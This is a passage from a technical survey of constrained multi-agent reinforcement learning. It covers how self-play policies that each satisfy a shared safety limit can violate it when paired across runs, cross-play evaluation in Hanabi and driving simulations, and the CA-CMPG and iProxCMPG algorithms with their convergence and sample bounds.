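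Low regret of this kind also doesn't mean a policy is hard to exploit. Suppose that in matching pennies, player 1 pays 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. Every policy has an expected payment of 1/2 against the equilibrium policy, which shows heads half the time. The regret is therefore zero whatever policies the players use, even if player 1 always shows heads and an opponent who notices could collect 1 every time.

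## Self-play between partners: safe policies that cannot be recombined

A team that trains together through self-play learns how to divide a shared limit, and a partner from another team may have learned a different division. This mismatch can arise even though partners who share a reward, unlike opponents, have no reason to exploit each other.

### An arc of safe equilibria

In the matrix game, two agents choose action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, earn a common reward of $3-p-q+3pq$, and must keep $pq\le 1/2$. Every pair with

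$$pq=\tfrac12,\qquad \tfrac12\le p\le 1,\qquad \tfrac12\le q\le 1$$

is a constrained Nash equilibrium. Agent 1 gains $3q-1$ per unit by which it raises $p$, and this is at least 1/2 because $q\ge 1/2$. It therefore wants $p$ as high as possible, but the limit stops it at $1/(2q)$, where it already is. The same holds for agent 2 with the roles exchanged.

These pairs form an arc from $(0.5,1)$ to $(1,0.5)$. The reward along it is $4.5-(p+q)$, which is 3 at the ends and 3.09 in the middle. A team at one end therefore loses less than 3% of the best reward, and neither agent can recover that loss alone. (The game has two more constrained equilibria, $(0,0)$ and $(1/3,1/3)$, both well inside the limit.)

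Small details of training decide where a run ends. Suppose two runs start at $(0.5,0.5)$ and the agents move one at a time to their best permitted response. If agent 1 moves first, it uses up all the slack and the run ends at $(1,0.5)$. If agent 2 moves first, the run ends at $(0.5,1)$. Both runs respect the limit from start to finish, but their agents do not fit together:

| Agent 1 from | Agent 2 from | $(p,q)$ | Reward | Cost |
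|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | First run | (1, 0.5) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Second run | Second run | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0.5 |
| First run | Second run | (1, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Second run | First run | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.75 | 0.25 |

One mixed team reaches twice the safety limit, and the other is safe but earns less reward than either original team. Tests of the original teams cannot reveal this, because both meet the limit exactly.

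The ends of the arc are not special. If agent 1 finished with probability $p_A$ in one run and $p_B$ in another, the two mixed teams have costs

$$\frac{p_A}{2p_B}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{p_B}{2p_A}.$$

As in the cycle of simultaneous updates, the costs of the two mixed teams multiply to 1/4, so exactly one team exceeds the limit of 1/2 unless both runs ended at the same point. The excess can be small. With $p_A=0.72$ and $p_B=0.70$, the higher cost is 0.514.

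### Why opponents can exchange policies

The freedom to mix equilibrium policies in an unconstrained zero-sum game follows from the equilibrium conditions. Let $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ be equilibria, with $f(x,y)$ again the payment from player 1 to player 2. Neither player gains by switching to its policy from the other equilibrium, which gives four inequalities:

$$f(x_1,y_1)\le f(x_2,y_1)\le f(x_2,y_2)\le f(x_1,y_2)\le f(x_1,y_1).$$

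The chain of inequalities begins and ends with the same payment, so all the payments in it are equal. Player 2 cannot get more than this amount against $x_1$, and player 1 cannot pay less against $y_2$. Therefore $(x_1,y_2)$ is also an equilibrium.

The chain closes because the players have opposite goals. For partners, both equilibrium conditions at $(x_1,y_1)$ mean only that neither agent can raise the common reward by switching alone, so they put no lower bound on what a mixed pair earns. Without a limit, for example, the matrix game has equilibria at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which earn 3 and 4, but an agent from one paired with an agent from the other earns 2. A mismatch between unconstrained partners thus lowers their reward. A shared limit adds the risk that the mixed pair is forbidden, and this can happen to opponents too, as it does with the transmitter and the jammer.

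### One policy for both cars

Self-play often uses a single policy for every agent. If the two cars at the crossing run the same policy and see nothing that distinguishes them, then $p=q$, and the collision limit $pq\le 0.1$ allows each car to go with probability at most $\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.316$. Exactly one car then crosses in

$$2\times 0.316\times 0.684\approx 43\%$$

of approaches. Both go and collide in 10%, and both wait in the remaining 47%. If the designer instead assigns roles, so that one car always goes and the other always waits, one car crosses every time and they never collide.

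A stricter limit makes the shared policy almost useless. If the cars may collide only once in 10,000 approaches, each can go with probability 0.01, and exactly one crosses in about 2% of approaches. The cars could keep trying until somebody goes, but then the risk accumulates. If each car goes with probability 0.316 per attempt, 19% of meetings end in a collision. To reduce collisions to one in 10,000 meetings, each car would have to go with probability 0.0002, and it would take about 2,500 attempts on average before either went.

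Neither car can improve on this policy alone without breaking the safety limit, because $(0.316,0.316)$ is one of the constrained equilibria. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves a similar result without constraints, showing that if a shared policy is locally optimal for a team with a common reward, no single agent can improve on it. The proof requires that an agent can always move a little probability onto any action. A binding limit may forbid this, so the proof does not directly cover the crossing.

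*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) studies a game where two agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. Independent copies of one policy succeed at most half the time. In the paper's method, every agent draws a random number at each step and broadcasts it. A neural network then uses the ranking of these numbers to give the agents different roles. This raised the success rate to 100%, while the deterministic baselines stayed near 50%. However, a policy trained with two agents and three actions failed when a third agent joined.

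The same idea would work at the crossing if the car with the higher number went first. The broadcast numbers would act as a correlated signal. But both cars must use the same rule. If one was trained in a run where the lower number goes first, they either both go or both wait.

Agents can also use their observations to take different roles. Suppose each car sees which road it is on. One training run may produce a policy that gives priority to the northern road, and another may produce one that gives priority to the eastern road. Each policy is safe when both cars use it. But if a car with the first policy arrives from the north as a car with the second arrives from the east, both go, and if they swap roads, both wait.

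### Testing agents from separate runs

Cross-play tests exactly this kind of mismatch. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ as

$$\tfrac12\big[V^r(\pi_1,\pi'_2)+V^r(\pi'_1,\pi_2)\big].$$

Researchers train the same algorithm several times with different random seeds, pair agents from different runs, and compare the average score over all pairs with the average self-play score. A large drop means the agents rely on conventions from their own run.

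For the two runs at the ends of the arc, the cross-play score is $(4+2.75)/2=3.375$, higher than the self-play score of 3, but the average cross-play cost is 0.625. Along the whole arc, the cross-play score exceeds the average self-play score by three times the excess cost, so if only reward is measured, violating the constraint looks like better cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Cross-play evaluations of constrained agents must therefore also record the cost of each pairing separately.

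Without a limit, the losses can be large. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents trained with a standard self-play method scored 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they trained with but 2.52 with partners from other runs, because a hint that meant "discard" in one run could mean "play" in another.

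Other-Play addresses this problem by training a policy with a partner that uses the same policy under a random relabelling of states and actions. Each relabelling leaves the game unchanged, such as permuting the card colours in Hanabi. In the simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but separate runs choose different ones. Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that strangers can tell apart from the rest.

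In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. An extra training task, in which agents predict whether their cards are playable, raised it to 17.65 alone and to 22.07 when combined with Other-Play. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 people to play with both kinds of agent. With the Other-Play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives through wrongly played cards in 45% of games. With a self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds, so cross-play between very similar runs overstated how well it would play with people.

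Other-Play would also make separate runs compatible at the crossing, but it would restrict how often the cars can go. Swapping the roads leaves the rewards and the limit unchanged, so a car cannot assume that its partner labels the roads the same way. If a policy goes with probability $a$ from one road and $b$ from the other, random relabelling makes each car go with probability $m=(a+b)/2$, independently of the other. The limit requires $m^2\le 0.1$, so each car can again go with probability at most 0.316. A small fine for going from one of the roads would fix this by breaking the symmetry, as the 0.9 lever does. Every run that maximises the total reward would then give the other road priority.

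Other-Play can also leave ties between incompatible strategies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round lever game. Partners who choose the same lever in the first round can coordinate again if both repeat their choice or both switch. These strategies score equally under Other-Play, but if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round.

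*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) presents a successor whose basic version avoids conventions. In three-player Hanabi, it scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, while Other-Play dropped from 23.98 to 17.36. With a bot that imitates human players, the two methods scored only 13.10 and 12.18. Agents that coordinate well with other runs of their own algorithm can still do poorly with a different kind of partner.

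In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) use a simpler remedy. They give agents a bonus for keeping their action choices random during training, and often make them pick their most probable action afterwards. They prove that, with exact gradients and a table of action probabilities, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same joint policy. The method produced nearly perfect cross-play in Hanabi. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree produced very poor policies.

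In the last step of this method, each agent switches to always playing its most probable action, which can violate a limit on expected cost. In the matrix game, two agents that each choose action 2 with probability 0.707 are exactly at the limit. After the switch, both always choose action 2 and the expected cost doubles. At the crossing, the same step makes an agent that goes with probability 0.316 always wait.

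Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents trained with different implementations of Other-Play can work together, as they would need to if separate companies built them. Across 11 implementations, agents averaged 4.85 points in Yokai with partners from another implementation and 4.89 with partners from other training runs of the same implementation. This is reassuring, but the test covers one game and one training algorithm, and the scores again measure only reward.

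### Collisions with unfamiliar drivers

Few studies report how often agents break a safety requirement when paired with partners they did not train with. The clearest recent figures come from driving simulations, where training penalises collisions but sets no limit on their expected number.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, with copies of the policy driving all the moving vehicles. They then staged 63 meetings between two copies, one on a main road and the other behind a stop line on a side road. The two cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one case.

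The copies had therefore found a working convention that differs from the traffic rules. The training had no reward or penalty for stop lines, so it did not favour the legal convention over others. In tests with vehicles controlled by other software, the policy sometimes failed to yield, which caused two of its 15 collisions with vehicles, both at four-way stops. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

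Their training data also show that a careful driver can do little alone to prevent collisions. Each car had a randomly chosen penalty for collisions. In 49% of collisions, at least one car had a penalty in the lowest tenth of the range, although fewer than one pair in five included such a car. The other car's penalty made little difference.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested the same policies in traffic made up of their own copies and in recorded human traffic. The policy trained by pure self-play collided in 1.0% of test scenarios with copies and 2.7% with recorded drivers, including 2.1% where it was at fault. The recorded drivers follow their original paths and cannot brake for the policy, so the increase may reflect their inability to react as well as conflicting conventions.

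They then trained another policy with a penalty for departing from a model of human driving, which they had fitted to only 30 minutes of data. At-fault collisions with recorded drivers fell to 0.7%, and collisions with copies fell to 0.2%. This suggests that conventions explain a good part of the problem, since the recorded drivers were just as unresponsive as before. However, the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%.

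A shared model of human driving may also keep policies from separate runs compatible. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) starts self-play from such a model and penalises departures from it. Across five runs, agents reached their goals about as often with partners from other runs as with their own. The cross-play results do not list collisions separately, so they are weaker evidence about safety than about successful trips. Agents reached their goals less often when recorded drivers replaced the copies of the policy, perhaps because those drivers did not make room when the policy merged.

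### Varied partners, roles and conventions

Training with many partners discourages an agent from relying on the habits of one, but the resulting policy depends on whether the cost limit applies to the average over partners or to each partner. Suppose agent 1 in the matrix game trains with partners whose $q$ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and cannot tell them apart. If the limit applies to the average, agent 1 may use $p=2/3$, because the average $q$ is 0.75. Its cost with a partner at $q=1$ is then 0.667, which is above the limit. If the limit applies to every partner, agent 1 must keep $p\le 0.5$, which amounts to giving each agent a fixed separate limit. Two agents that both train this way get a reward of 2.75 and leave half the allowance unused.

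The results for reward are mixed as well. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents for Hanabi, but this did not produce high cross-play scores. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that training with varied partners often fails to prepare agents for new ones. Its method blocks parts of the state during training, which exposes agents to a wider range of imperfect partners. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), agents from two standard population methods did worse when the procedure for generating partners changed. Using partners with human-like limits on perception and movement avoided this drop, but the planned test with people has not yet been run.

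In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) vary the tasks and keep a single training partner. Their agents cooperated better with people than the baselines did, and the researchers suggest that training on many tasks encourages general norms. Under a shared limit, such norms would also have to determine how much of the allowance each agent gets.

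An agent could instead identify its partner and adapt. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) combines this approach with explicit constraints, for settings such as a warehouse where a company controls only one of the robots. Some teammates slow down to avoid crashes and others drive recklessly, so the aim is to match the robot's policy to its teammate's type. This addresses safety with unknown partners directly, but evidence about cautious teammates cannot show that a policy is safe with a reckless one. The robot also has to avoid crashing while it identifies the type.

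Assigned roles avoid this delay, but somebody has to assign them. Patil and colleagues point out that when agents are identical and nobody outside imposes an order, agreeing on who goes first is itself the coordination problem. Traffic law provides such an order for cars, and a policy can learn to follow it from human driving data. This protection fails when a partner breaks the convention, because a car that always takes its right of way will hit any driver who fails to yield.

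## Taking turns: coordinate ascent in constrained Markov potential games

Simultaneous updates break a shared limit because each agent uses the same slack. If only one agent changes its policy at a time, its check of the limit is still correct when the change takes effect. Alatur and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm, CA-CMPG (coordinate ascent for constrained Markov potential games), and prove that it reaches an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium. They adapt it from Nash-CA, a method by Song, Mei and Bai for potential games without constraints.

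### One agent moves and the others hold still

The agents start from a joint policy $\pi^0$ that respects the limit and agree on a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Each round $t$ then goes as follows:

1. Every agent $i$ computes a response $\hat\pi_i$ to the current policies of the others. The response must lie in the agent's feasible response set and earn within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best permitted reward.
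2. Every agent works out its gain, $V^{r_i}(\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^{t-1})-V^{r_i}(\pi^{t-1})$.
3. If the largest gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the agent with that gain adopts its response, and all the others keep their policies.
4. If no gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the algorithm stops and returns the current joint policy.

The computation in step 1 is a single-agent problem. Agent $i$ averages the cost over what its partners do,

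$$\tilde c_h(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}c_h(s,a_i,a_{-i})\,\pi_{-i,h}^{t-1}(a_{-i}\mid s),$$

and treats its reward and the transitions in the same way. At the crossing, if car 2 goes half the time, going costs car 1 an expected 0.5 and waiting costs nothing. These averages stay constant as long as the partners hold still. Agent $i$ therefore faces an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, which has no duality gap, and can use a Lagrange multiplier to solve it.

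### Why the process stops

When one agent changes its policy, the potential $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. Every update therefore raises $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$, even if it makes the other agents worse off.

The potential cannot rise forever. To compare any two joint policies, replace the agents' policies one at a time. Each replacement changes $\Phi$ by the change in one agent's reward, which is at most $H$ if rewards per step lie between 0 and 1. After $n$ replacements, $\Phi$ has changed by at most $nH$, so there is room for fewer than

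$$\frac{nH}{\varepsilon/2}=\frac{2nH}{\varepsilon}$$

updates. When the algorithm stops, no agent's computed response gains more than $\varepsilon/2$, and the best permitted response is at most another $\varepsilon/2$ better. The final policy is therefore an $\varepsilon$-approximate constrained Nash equilibrium.

At the crossing, each car earns 1 for going and the limit is $pq\le 0.1$. If both cars always wait, either can gain 1 by switching to always going, and the algorithm breaks the tie arbitrarily. If it picks car 1, that car moves to $p=1$, and car 2 can then raise $q$ to 0.1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound allows 40 rounds, but two updates are enough. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, car 2's gain of 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.125, so the algorithm stops with car 2 always waiting.

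The proof would also work if the agents accepted any gain above $\varepsilon/2$ instead of the largest. They could take turns in a fixed order and stop once no agent has such a gain.

### Every policy along the way must be safe

An agent adopts a new policy only if it respects the shared limit given its partners' current policies. The partners keep those policies during the agent's turn, so the new joint policy is safe too. By induction, if the first joint policy is safe, so is every later one the algorithm adopts. The constraint must be shared for this to hold, because an agent that checks only its own limit could cause a partner to exceed a different one.

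The algorithm would not correct a violation. Suppose the agents start at the unsafe pair $(1,1)$ in the matrix game, where the limit is $pq\le 1/2$. Any permitted response would lower the reward, so the algorithm stops and returns $(1,1)$, where $pq$ is twice the limit.

Small errors can become permanent in the same way. Alatur and colleagues warn that the algorithm may get stuck at an unsafe policy if the single-agent solver can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. For example, if the agents start at $(0.5,0.5)$, agent 1 moves to 1 and agent 2 then moves to $0.5+\varepsilon$. Returning to the limit would lower either agent's reward, so neither does. One remedy is to give the solver a slightly stricter limit, so that the policy stays within the true limit despite the solver's errors.

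### The matrix game from different starts

From $(0.5,0.5)$, the first agent to move uses up all the slack in the constraint, as in the two runs that produced incompatible policies, and the algorithm stops at a reward of 3. To reach the best safe reward of 3.09 from $(1,0.5)$, agent 1 would have to lower its probability to 0.707 before agent 2 could raise its own. The algorithm never makes that first change because it would reduce the reward to 2.85, and the algorithm only accepts updates that don't reduce the reward.

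The starting policy therefore largely determines the result:

| Start $(p,q)$ | Agent that moves | End | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | (0, 0) | 3 |
| (1, 0) | Agent 1, or agent 2 | (0, 0), or (1, 0.5) | 3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Agent 1, or agent 2 | (1, 0.5), or (0.5, 1) | 3 |
| (0.5, 0.707) | Agent 1 | (0.707, 0.707) | 3.09 |

In the last row, agent 1 can gain 0.23 and agent 2 only 0.15, so agent 1 moves. It reaches the best pair only because agent 2 already had the right probability.

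Alatur and colleagues also consider a variant in which the agents earn 3 instead of 2 when their actions differ. The reward is then $3+pq$, and the best safe value is 3.5. There is no duality gap, but at the optimal multiplier of 1 every pair of policies has the same Lagrangian value, so the agents cannot use the multiplier to choose between pairs. If they take turns starting from $(0.5,0.5)$, they reach 3.5 in one move. But from $(0,0)$ neither agent can gain alone, and the reward stays at 3.

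These losses are small, but who moves first can matter a great deal when the agents have different interests. At the crossing, the first car to move ends up going every time, and the other goes one time in ten. Agents that report their own gains would therefore have a reason to exaggerate them, but the convergence proof assumes they report honestly.

### Finding a safe start

Finding a safe joint policy may be computationally hard in general. Alatur and colleagues describe two cases where they consider it easy.

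If there is only one constraint, the agents can ignore their rewards and look for the joint policy with the lowest cost. This is an ordinary decision problem for one controller that picks every agent's action, so it has a deterministic solution. That solution splits into a separate policy for each agent without loss, because it has no random choices to correlate. It is safe if any safe policy exists. At the crossing, the method might return (wait, wait) or (go, wait). However, the controller has to consider every joint action, and ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million of them.

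With several constraints, a deterministic solution may not be enough. Suppose each car must also go at least half the time. A traffic light that alternates between the cars satisfies all three constraints, but cars that choose independently would collide in at least 25% of approaches, so no product policy is safe.

In the other case, each agent moves through its own states, unaffected by the others, and the shared cost is the sum of their individual costs. Transmitters with a limit on their total power are an example. With one constraint, the agents can minimise the shared cost by each minimising its own cost separately.

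When there are several constraints, Alatur and colleagues tell each agent to minimise the largest of its costs, but this can fail to find a safe start. Suppose one agent has two actions, the first with costs 0 and 1 and the second with costs 0.6 and 0.6. The limits are 0 and 1, and the other agents cause no costs. Only the first action is safe, but the rule selects the second because its largest cost is lower. A linear program over all the agents' state-action frequencies would find a safe start if one exists, because every cost in this case is linear in those frequencies.

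### The Slater constant

So far the agents have known how their actions change the state. If they have to learn this from samples, the difficulty depends on how much slack each agent can secure on its own. Alatur and colleagues measure this with the Slater constant,

$$\zeta=\min_{j}\,\min_{i}\,\min_{\pi_{-i}}\,\max_{\pi_i}\,\big\{\alpha_j-V^{c_j}(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big\}.$$

$\zeta$ is the smallest slack that any agent can be left with on any constraint after lowering that constraint's cost as far as it can. The minimum covers all policies the other agents could follow, including unsafe ones.

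The matrix game has $\zeta=1/2$ and the crossing has $\zeta=0.1$. With three cars and a limit of 0.1 on any collision, $\zeta=-0.9$. The learning guarantees require $\zeta>0$, so they do not cover the three-car game.

A small $\zeta$ increases the number of samples needed for learning because the solver must use a stricter limit to allow for errors in its estimates. Tightening the limit by $\Delta$ can reduce the reward by up to about $4\Delta H/\zeta$, so keeping the error to order $\varepsilon$ requires a $\Delta$ of order at most $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. The solver must estimate costs to about that precision, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the precision. Tightening the limit at the crossing from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the main term of the bound by 100.

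### How many samples it takes

The learning version assumes that the agents know the rewards and costs but not the transitions. In each round, they run their current joint policy for several episodes to estimate its rewards. Each agent then solves its own problem to accuracy $\varepsilon/4$ while the others keep their policies fixed, and the agents test the candidate policy. With enough test episodes, every estimate is within $\varepsilon/8$ of the true value. An estimated gain above $\varepsilon/2$ then implies a true gain above $\varepsilon/4$, and the bound on the number of rounds doubles to $4nH/\varepsilon$.

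The number of samples depends on how an agent can explore. With a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and actions, a solver works in three steps:

1. It samples every state and action equally often and builds an estimated model.
2. It applies the multiplier method to that model under the stricter limit.
3. It averages the state-action frequencies of all the policies it has computed and converts the average into one policy.

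The last step avoids the random draw between safe and unsafe policies that caused trouble for the multiplier methods. It works here because only one agent's policy varies. Each turn needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and there are on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The main term for the whole algorithm is

$$\frac{n\,|S|\,H^8\sum_i|A_i|}{\varepsilon^3\zeta^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A_i|$ the number of agent $i$'s actions. The numbers of actions add up instead of multiplying, so ten agents with five actions each contribute a factor of 50. Nash-CA also needs order $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples without constraints, but its bound has no $\zeta$ and grows more slowly with $H$.

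Without a simulator, the agents can learn only by running policies, and they may want every one of those policies to be safe. Alatur and colleagues use DOPE for this, a single-agent algorithm by Bura and colleagues that keeps all its trial policies within the limit with high probability. At the start of each turn, the learning agent needs a policy that stays below the limit by some margin $c\le\zeta$. DOPE has to try on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ policies before one of them is good enough, and picking it out takes another $1/\varepsilon^2$ or so episodes per policy. Over all rounds this gives

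$$\frac{n\,|S|^2H^{10}\sum_i|A_i|}{\varepsilon^5c^2}.$$

Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this bound by 32 and the simulator bound by 8. For two cars at the crossing with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bounds are about 80 million and 800,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are worst-case bounds, and two cars would surely need far fewer samples. Alatur and colleagues leave open whether the exponent of 5 reflects the difficulty of safe exploration or can be reduced.

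### Two experiments

Both of Alatur and colleagues' experiments use known transitions, so they test the turn-taking but not the sample bounds.

In the first, two agents start in the bottom-left cell of a 4×4 grid and have six moves. The target cell is worth 10 and two other cells are worth 1 and 2. The agents share the sum of their rewards and incur a cost of 1 whenever they meet on a cell other than the start or the target. The expected cost cannot exceed 0.1. Here $\zeta=0.1$, because an agent can always stay on the starting cell by pushing against the edge of the grid.

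Across 20 runs, the agents began at a cost of 0 and settled close to the limit within about five cycles, with each agent solving its problem once per cycle. In the resulting policy, agent 1 takes one fixed route, while agent 2 chooses between two routes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. They collide with probability 0.1. As at the crossing, one agent follows its route without restriction and the other randomises to stay within the limit.

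For comparison, one solution of the dual problem sends both agents along routes on which they always collide once, which incurs ten times the permitted cost. The multiplier method can therefore return an unsafe policy in a game with several steps, though this example doesn't show how often it would do so in training.

The other experiment has eight agents, two steps and four actions, A to D. Each action gives a higher reward when more agents choose it, and D gives the highest. The agents start in either a safe state or an unsafe state with lower rewards, with equal probability. If more than four agents choose the same action in the safe state, all eight move to the unsafe state, and they can return only by spreading equally over the four actions. They incur a cost of 1 if more than four choose the same action in the unsafe state at the first step. The limit on expected cost is 0.5.

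Alatur and colleagues report that over 50 runs the agents reached an equilibrium with a cost near the limit. In the unsafe state at the first step, the agents split equally between C and D, although all would have preferred D without the constraint. But the constraint cannot cause this split in the game as described. The cost arises only when the game starts in the unsafe state, which happens half the time, so even if all eight agents always chose D there, the expected cost would be exactly 0.5, which is within the limit. Because the constraint never rules anything out, the experiment is weak evidence that the method handles a binding limit with many agents.

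Alatur and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that the game may not have a potential either. If it doesn't, the convergence theorem doesn't apply to it, even though the agents did settle.

### The price of a schedule

The algorithm requires a safe starting point, an agreed order, and agents that keep their policies fixed while another learns. It can be slow, since every agent solves a full decision problem in every round and only one of the solutions is used. In the worst case the agents solve $2n^2H/\varepsilon$ such problems, which is 20,000 for ten agents, 100 steps and a tolerance of 1% of the highest possible reward.

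A single operator who trains a fleet in simulation can arrange all this, but separate owners may not be able to. Jordan and colleagues give the example of a marketplace for distributed energy, where participants compete and have no reason to coordinate. Their algorithm lets all agents update at once by limiting the size of each update. Jordan and Kamgarpour also avoid turn-taking, in games where the agents receive exact gradients.

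The simulator version of the algorithm assumes that the agents know $\zeta$. The later zero-sum test by Feng and colleagues can supply a lower bound on $\zeta$, and this use of the test does not depend on their faulty duality theorem. With more than two agents, the bound may be too pessimistic, because the test's single opponent can correlate its actions in ways that independent agents cannot. A negative result is also inconclusive, because solving the zero-sum game more accurately might make it positive.

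The potential need not be exact. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, show that every finite Markov game has a function that tracks each agent's gains to within some error $\kappa$. They also analyse a similar turn-based method, sequential maximum improvement, for games without coupled constraints. The argument for CA-CMPG carries over if $\kappa<\varepsilon/2$, because each update then raises the function by at least $\varepsilon/2-\kappa$. In a game far from having a potential, $\kappa$ is large, so the agents would have to accept a large $\varepsilon$.

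## Simultaneous updates with proximal steps: the iProxCMPG algorithm

Agents that cannot take turns must update at the same time without using the same constraint slack twice. Jordan and colleagues propose iProxCMPG, an independent proximal-policy algorithm for constrained Markov potential games. In each round, the agents approximately solve a simplified game that penalises moving far from their current policies. Each agent's part of the computation uses only its own policy and rewards and the shared cost.

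### The proximal problem

Any joint policy that maximises the potential $\Phi$ within the limit is a constrained Nash equilibrium, so the agents could try to climb $\Phi$ together. But $\Phi$ need not be concave, and the joint feasible set need not be convex. Jordan and colleagues therefore replace the problem with a series of easier ones. If $\pi^t$ is the joint policy after $t$ rounds, the next one should solve

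$$\max_{\pi}\ \Phi(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi-\pi^t\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^c(\pi)+\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi-\pi^t\|^2+\beta\le\alpha,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\beta>0$ a safety margin. (They minimise instead of maximising, which only reverses the signs.)

Suppose the gradients of $\Phi$ and $V^c$ change at most $L$ times as fast as the policy. Then the second derivatives of both functions lie between $-L$ and $L$ in every direction. With $\eta=1/(2L)$, the penalty adds $2L$ to the second derivative of the cost, which is then at least $L$, so the penalised cost is strongly convex. The same is true of the penalised objective when it is written as a minimisation. Each round therefore has exactly one solution, and gradient steps cannot get stuck anywhere else. The solution also satisfies the limit with a margin, because its cost is at most $\alpha-\beta$ minus the penalty.

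In the matrix game with reward $3-p-q+3pq$ and limit $pq\le1/2$, $L=3$ if distance is measured in $p$ and $q$. The step size is then $\eta=1/6$, and the penalty is three times the squared distance. With $\beta=0$, exact solutions from $(0.5,0.5)$ go as follows:

| Round | $p=q$ | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.478 | 3.05 |
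| 3 | 0.706 | 0.499 | 3.08 |

Both agents move in every round, and they approach the best safe pair from below. When they instead made simultaneous best responses from the same start, they incurred twice the permitted cost, and when they took turns, they stopped at $(1,0.5)$ with a reward of 3.

Solving the proximal problem can even move the agents away from $(1,0.5)$. Neither agent gains by moving alone there, but they gain if agent 1 lowers its probability while agent 2 raises its own. An exact proximal step goes to about $(0.977,0.510)$ and raises the reward to 3.008, and further steps continue towards the middle of the arc. But no small joint move from $(0,0)$ helps, so the agents stay there with a reward of 3.

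At the crossing, two cars that start with identical policies continue to have identical policies as they update, and they end at about $(0.316,0.316)$, the equilibrium with the lowest total reward. If their starting policies differ slightly, the difference grows until one car has almost complete priority.

### When to follow the reward and when to follow the cost

No agent can solve the proximal problem alone, since it knows neither $\Phi$ nor its partners' policies. Jordan and colleagues approximate the solution with an inner loop of $K$ steps, which they adapt from an optimisation method by Lan and Zhou. At each step, all agents play their current policies and estimate the cost. Then they update simultaneously:

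1. If the estimated cost is at most $\alpha-\beta+\delta_k$, agent $i$ follows its reward gradient:
$$\pi_i\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}\Big[\pi_i+\nu_k\nabla_{\pi_i}V^{r_i}(\pi)-\frac{\nu_k}{\eta}(\pi_i-\pi_i^t)\Big].$$
2. Otherwise, it follows its cost gradient downhill:
$$\pi_i\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}\Big[\pi_i-\nu_k\nabla_{\pi_i}V^{c}(\pi)-\frac{\nu_k}{\eta}(\pi_i-\pi_i^t)\Big].$$

Here $\nu_k$ is the inner step size, and $\delta_k$ is a tolerance that shrinks towards zero. The last term pulls the agent back towards its policy at the start of the round. The projection only ensures that the action probabilities are valid, so it does not involve the coupled constraint.

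After $K$ steps, the agents draw one step at random from the second half of the loop, considering only steps with an acceptable cost and favouring later ones. Their policies at that step become $\pi^{t+1}$. Lan and Zhou's original method averages the candidate policies instead, but the expected cost is not convex, so an average of safe policies may be unsafe.

The switching rule checks the cost without the movement penalty, because an agent cannot tell how far its partners have moved. In the first round of the matrix game, the agents therefore go past 0.631 and approach 0.667. That is still safe, with a cost of 0.444, but the exact proximal problem would not allow it.

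In the next round they overshoot the limit. With $\beta=0$, no tolerance and steps of $\nu_k=0.01$, both climb from 0.667 to 0.705 and then to 0.714, where the cost is 0.509. Both then follow the cost gradient back to 0.704. A margin of $\beta=0.02$ would prevent this particular violation, because the agents would turn back when the cost passed 0.48.

### Why separate updates make one joint step

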